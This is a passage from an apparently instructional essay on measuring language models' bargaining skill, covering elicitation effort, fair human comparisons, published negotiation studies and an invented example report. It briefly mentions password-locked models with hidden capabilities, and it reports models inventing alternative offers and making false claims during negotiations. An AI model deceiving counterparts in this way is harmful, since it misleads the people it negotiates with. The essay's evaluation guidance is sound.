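| A determined user could get $62 from it | The best result with that user's tools, time and number of attempts | Someone assessing the risk of fraud |
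| It can't get more than $64 | Failure despite methods that would probably have produced a higher price if one were possible | Someone deciding that a risk is low enough to ignore |

Repeated trials matter for claims about what a model can do. If the seller gets $58 or more from 18 of 20 new buyers, its true success rate under those conditions is probably between 68% and 99%. One success in 20 is poor evidence of a dependable skill, though one success may be enough for a fraudster.

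The third claim depends on who the user is. Anyone with a good computer can fine-tune a small open model, but someone using a company's chat website can only change the prompt.

"Can" needs only one set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds, whereas "cannot" covers every set of conditions that someone could create. Failure therefore counts against a skill only as far as the elicitation was thorough. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that the seller has a hidden skill, and that the tester's methods would reveal such a skill with probability *q*. If they reveal nothing, the chance that the skill exists falls from 50% to

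(1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*)

*q* might be 0.2 with a few quick rewordings, which leaves a 44% chance, or 0.9 with a long and varied effort, which leaves 9%. Nobody knows *q* for a real model, although the experiments with password-locked models give a rough idea.

### Fair comparisons with people

Many reports compare a model's score with a human one. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that such comparisons need the care that psychologists take with infants and animals. When researchers show babies an object floating without support, the babies stare at it for longer, so they seem to expect it to fall. Yet they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, partly because they can't control their hands well.

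Firestone proposes three ways to make a comparison fairer, with examples from programs that label photographs:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Changes too small for people to see could make a program label a cat as a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of such programs, only visible changes fooled them, and people who saw the altered cats briefly called them dogs too.
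- **Give people the machine's limits.** Programs labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects such as crossword puzzles. People who had to choose from the program's own list of labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each.** People's ability to recognise a cropped photograph collapsed below a certain size, while programs declined gradually. But researchers had chosen the crops by testing people. With crops chosen by testing programs, the programs collapsed suddenly as well.

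Some differences remain after this treatment. Nine image programs could barely learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best program still did not perform significantly above chance after a million. Firestone considers this a real difference, at least for programs of that design.

For bargaining, the first adjustment could be to limit a model to human typing speed, as the British persuasion researchers did. The second could be to give people only the case text, with no chance to ask what the exercise is for. The third applies to motivation, since researchers can pay people for every dollar they gain but have to tell a model that only the money counts.

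*Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) applies this argument to a comparison of people and models. Earlier researchers had tested both on sentences such as "The doctors that the cyclist by the trees visits are old", where "visits" has to agree with "cyclist" despite the plural nouns around it. The people first did 40 practice trials and received feedback throughout. The models got no instructions or examples, which Lampinen compares to shouting a question at a stranger in the street.

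Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022, did worse than guessing on the two hardest kinds of sentence when it was tested without a prompt. When the question came after two correct example sentences of an easier kind, the model made fewer errors than people on every kind. With eight examples, its error rate was below 10% on every kind.

The examples probably helped Chinchilla mainly by showing that correct grammar was expected, rather than by teaching it the grammar, because even with eight examples that had no nesting, it did much better than people on the hardest sentences. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that, on their first attempt after practice, people were not clearly better than chance at the hardest sentences, although the sample was small. The comparison still isn't exact, because the people looked for errors in Italian and the model chose verbs in English.

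The human benchmark in a comparison can be too low or too high. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, cites a study that compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 questions from an online forum with the answers physicians had posted there. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22% of the physicians'. Forum replies are unlikely to be physicians' best work. The opposite error is *anthropofabulation*, a term that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses for scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. A tester who faults a model for missing a trade between salary and start date should check how many people find it.

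A model's default score is best compared with the scores of people bargaining as they ordinarily would. If the model gets a scaffold and a carefully chosen prompt, the people should get training, notes and time to prepare. PieArena's students had training, so they were a demanding comparison for a model given only the case materials.

### Equal totals from different trades

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, first released in September 2025, gave people and models the same bargaining game. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player also has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. If blue chips are worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, both can gain when the first player trades blue chips for the second player's green ones.

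Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, with three offers each and no messages. Either of the other two players can accept an offer, and if both do, the software picks one of them at random.

The 216 participants, recruited online in the United States, played in groups of three with two, three or four colours. Each group played two games, for a total of 144 games and 1,296 offers. Participants earned $4 plus their gain from one of the games, about $12 on average. The researchers then replayed every game from the same starting position, replacing all three people in each group with GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, in versions from May 2024.

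The researchers' statistical agents made the offer with the highest expected gain, which is the gain multiplied by the estimated chance of acceptance. By this rule, an offer worth $3 with a 60% chance of acceptance ($1.80) beats one worth $1 with a 95% chance ($0.95).

The table shows each group's total gain as a percentage of the most it could have gained without making any player worse off.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
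|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, refined prompt | 68% | 64% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, plain prompt | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, refined prompt | 45% | 43% | 33% |
| Statistical agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o's totals did not differ significantly from people's in any version of the game. The refined prompt had the model draft several offers, and a second call to the model then chose one. This prompt brought no significant improvement, and with four colours it made Gemini significantly worse. These results are good evidence that the refined prompt didn't help these two models, but weak evidence that no prompt would.

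Reporting only the results from the refined prompt could still have led to a different conclusion about whether GPT-4o outperformed people. With three colours, it did significantly better than people with the refined prompt (*p* = 0.021) but not with the plain one, although its results with the two prompts didn't differ significantly from each other.

GPT-4o and the people reached similar totals in different ways. The next table covers the offers that other players accepted in the three-colour game.

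| Player making the offer | Chips given per chip received | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.04 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.39 | $0.33 |
| Statistical agents | 0.94 | $3.17 |

People offered roughly one chip for each chip they asked for, while GPT-4o gave away far more than it asked for. Within a group of GPT-4o players, this generosity doesn't lower the group's total, because the other players gain what one gives up. The totals therefore don't show how GPT-4o would do against people, who might accept its generous offers and make none in return. GPT-4o also often traded chips away early and so couldn't take a better offer later.

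The researchers suggest that training made the models so accommodating, but poor arithmetic may have contributed. The participants' screens calculated what an offer would be worth before they sent it. GPT-4o had to calculate this itself from a prompt that listed its chips and their values. The models sometimes made offers that lost money, even though the prompt included a rule against it. The test would be fairer if the models also received the calculated value of each offer before sending it.

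### How the price of a house moves

*LLM Rationalis?* compares models with humans on the course of each negotiation as well as the result. The seller of a house will accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated 100 times against a copy of the same model. The human results come from an earlier experiment with the same house.

People settled at a median of $230,000, exactly halfway. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer everything, while o4-mini settled at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500.

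To describe concessions, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

*y*(*x*) = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *y* is the offer at turn *x*, *d* is the middle of the curve, *b* is half the total distance the offers move, *a* is how quickly they move, and *c* shifts the movement earlier or later. The steepest part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|*a*| turns. In a negotiation of *T* turns, the researchers define rigidity as

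1 − 1.32 / (|*a*|*T*)

In a six-turn negotiation with *a* = 1, most of the movement happens within 1.32 turns, and rigidity is 0.78. With *a* = 0.3, the movement is spread over 4.4 turns, and rigidity is 0.27. Rigidity was 0.64 for human buyers and 0.72 for human sellers, so people tended to hold their position and then concede in a burst. It was 0.008 for GPT-4.1-mini's buyers, so they conceded steadily throughout.

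The prices are stronger evidence than the rigidity scores, because the negotiations lasted only five or six turns on average and each curve has four parameters fitted to just a few offers.

In six further scenarios, the researchers changed how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. With the full description of the house, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six, and GPT-4.1-nano settled between $233,800 and $235,000. Bargaining power had little effect on either model's price.

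The researchers also criticise the models for opening at $225,000 whatever the situation when playing buyers. But the buyer's prompts in these scenarios name $225,000 as the target price, so a buyer that opens there may be following instructions. GPT-4.1-nano's result is harder to excuse, because its buyers paid about $235,000 even when they had other houses to choose from and were in no hurry.

These results support a claim about what four small models usually did with these prompts. *LLM Rationalis?* goes further and claims "fundamental limitations" in what models can do. The researchers varied the situation but made no sustained effort to get any model to bargain as well as it could. Four small models from one company are also too narrow a sample to show that better models don't negotiate better. In TERMS-Bench, every newer model did far better than GPT-4o mini.

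### Reading an invented report

Suppose a report gives the following results for one model as a seller. The model negotiated 200 times in each condition, always with the same buyer program, and 60 trained people each negotiated once with that program. The standard deviation of the seller's share across negotiations was 25 percentage points.

| Condition | Average share of the surplus | 95% confidence interval |
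|---|---|---|
| Default | 42% | 38.5–45.5% |
| Best prompt | 51% | 47.5–54.5% |
| Scaffold | 55% | 51.5–58.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 63% | 59.5–66.5% |
| Trained people | 50% | 43.7–56.3% |

The report's readers might draw these conclusions:

| Sentence | Supported? |
|---|---|
| By default, the model averages less than trained people | Yes, as a seller to this buyer |
| With a good prompt, the model is as good as trained people | Not quite, because it could be about 6 points worse or 8 points better |
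| The scaffold works better than the prompt | No, the 4-point difference could be chance |
| Someone able to fine-tune the model could get 63% from it | Yes, given similar data and skill |
| The elicitation gap is 21 points | Yes, if training counts as elicitation; without it, the gap is 13 |
| The model can't get more than 63% | No |
| AI bargains better than people | No, this is one model in one role against one program |

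Two of these answers depend on how the intervals overlap. Readers often take any overlap to mean that there is no real difference, but the interval that matters is the one for the difference itself. The default model's interval overlaps slightly with the people's. The difference between them is 8 points, with a margin of

1.96 × √(25²/200 + 25²/60) ≈ 7.2 points

The true difference is therefore probably between about 1 and 15 points in the people's favor. The intervals for the prompt and the scaffold also overlap, but their 4-point difference is smaller than its margin of 4.9, so either could be better. If the tester had run only 50 negotiations in each condition, the margin for comparing two of the model's conditions would double to 9.8 points, and even the 9-point gain from the prompt would be uncertain.

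Suppose the report adds a second model, which gets 48% by default, and nobody has tried to improve its score. A headline saying that the first model beats the second by 55% to 48% would compare a scaffolded score with a default one. By default the second model leads by 6 points, and with its own scaffold it might reach 50% or 65%. A firm could still say that the first model did better with its scaffold than the second did without one, but to say which is the better negotiator, it would have to put similar effort into both.

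An average also can't show what the model usually does. A model could average 42% by getting close to 42% every time, or by getting 60% in seven negotiations out of ten and reaching no deal in the other three. In the second case, it usually gets more than half. A shop that can't risk losing sales would want to know which pattern to expect.

### What to report

The framework by Carro and colleagues covers a model's version and settings, and also separates the quality a tester cares about from the number used to measure it. In bargaining, the quality might be "gets good terms without cheating", but the model's share of the surplus measures only part of that.

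None of the framework's seven main headings covers how hard the tester worked to improve the score, so a report on bargaining needs to add that. The list below gives invented entries for the report above.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact version, tested 14 to 18 September 2026; temperature 1; 2,000 tokens per reply |
| Prompts | Full text of the plain prompt and of all 20 that the tester tried |
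| Elicitation effort | Prompts, 6 hours; scaffold, 4 days; fine-tuning, 2 weeks and 5,000 practice sales |
| Counterpart | Scripted buyer, with its rules published |
| Human comparison | 60 graduates of a negotiation course, paid by result, 30 minutes to prepare |
| Scenarios held back | 40 sales that played no part in choosing prompts or in training |
| Average and spread | Default 42%, standard deviation 25 points, no deal in 12% of negotiations |
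| Conduct | False claims in 10% of default negotiations and 35% after fine-tuning |

Listing all 20 prompts lets readers judge how much of the gain may come from picking the best one. The human entry needs as much detail as the model's. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that rigorous comparisons on the same task help support accurate claims about how well an algorithm does.

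The last row could change a firm's decision, because a firm that forbids lying can't expect 63% if the fine-tuned seller gets its extra 8 points by lying more. In *LLM Rationalis?*, o4-mini invented an alternative offer in about 7% of cases and people did so in 3%, a difference that prices alone would not show. If a model judges the seller's honesty, it should come from a different family, because Carro and colleagues warn that models tend to favour their own family's output.

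A small team can't spend two weeks fine-tuning every model it tests, and elicitation is never complete, because somebody may find a better prompt the day after the team publishes. But most claims don't need complete elicitation. A fair comparison of two models, for instance, needs only similar effort on both, which can be modest.

The effort of further testing is hardest to avoid for claims about what a model can't do. For these claims, an assessor can say in advance when testing will stop and record the gain from each stage. If the last two weeks of work had added half a point, the assessor would have some reason to think that more work of the same kind would add little. In the invented report, those two weeks added 8 points, so somebody will probably beat the 63% result.
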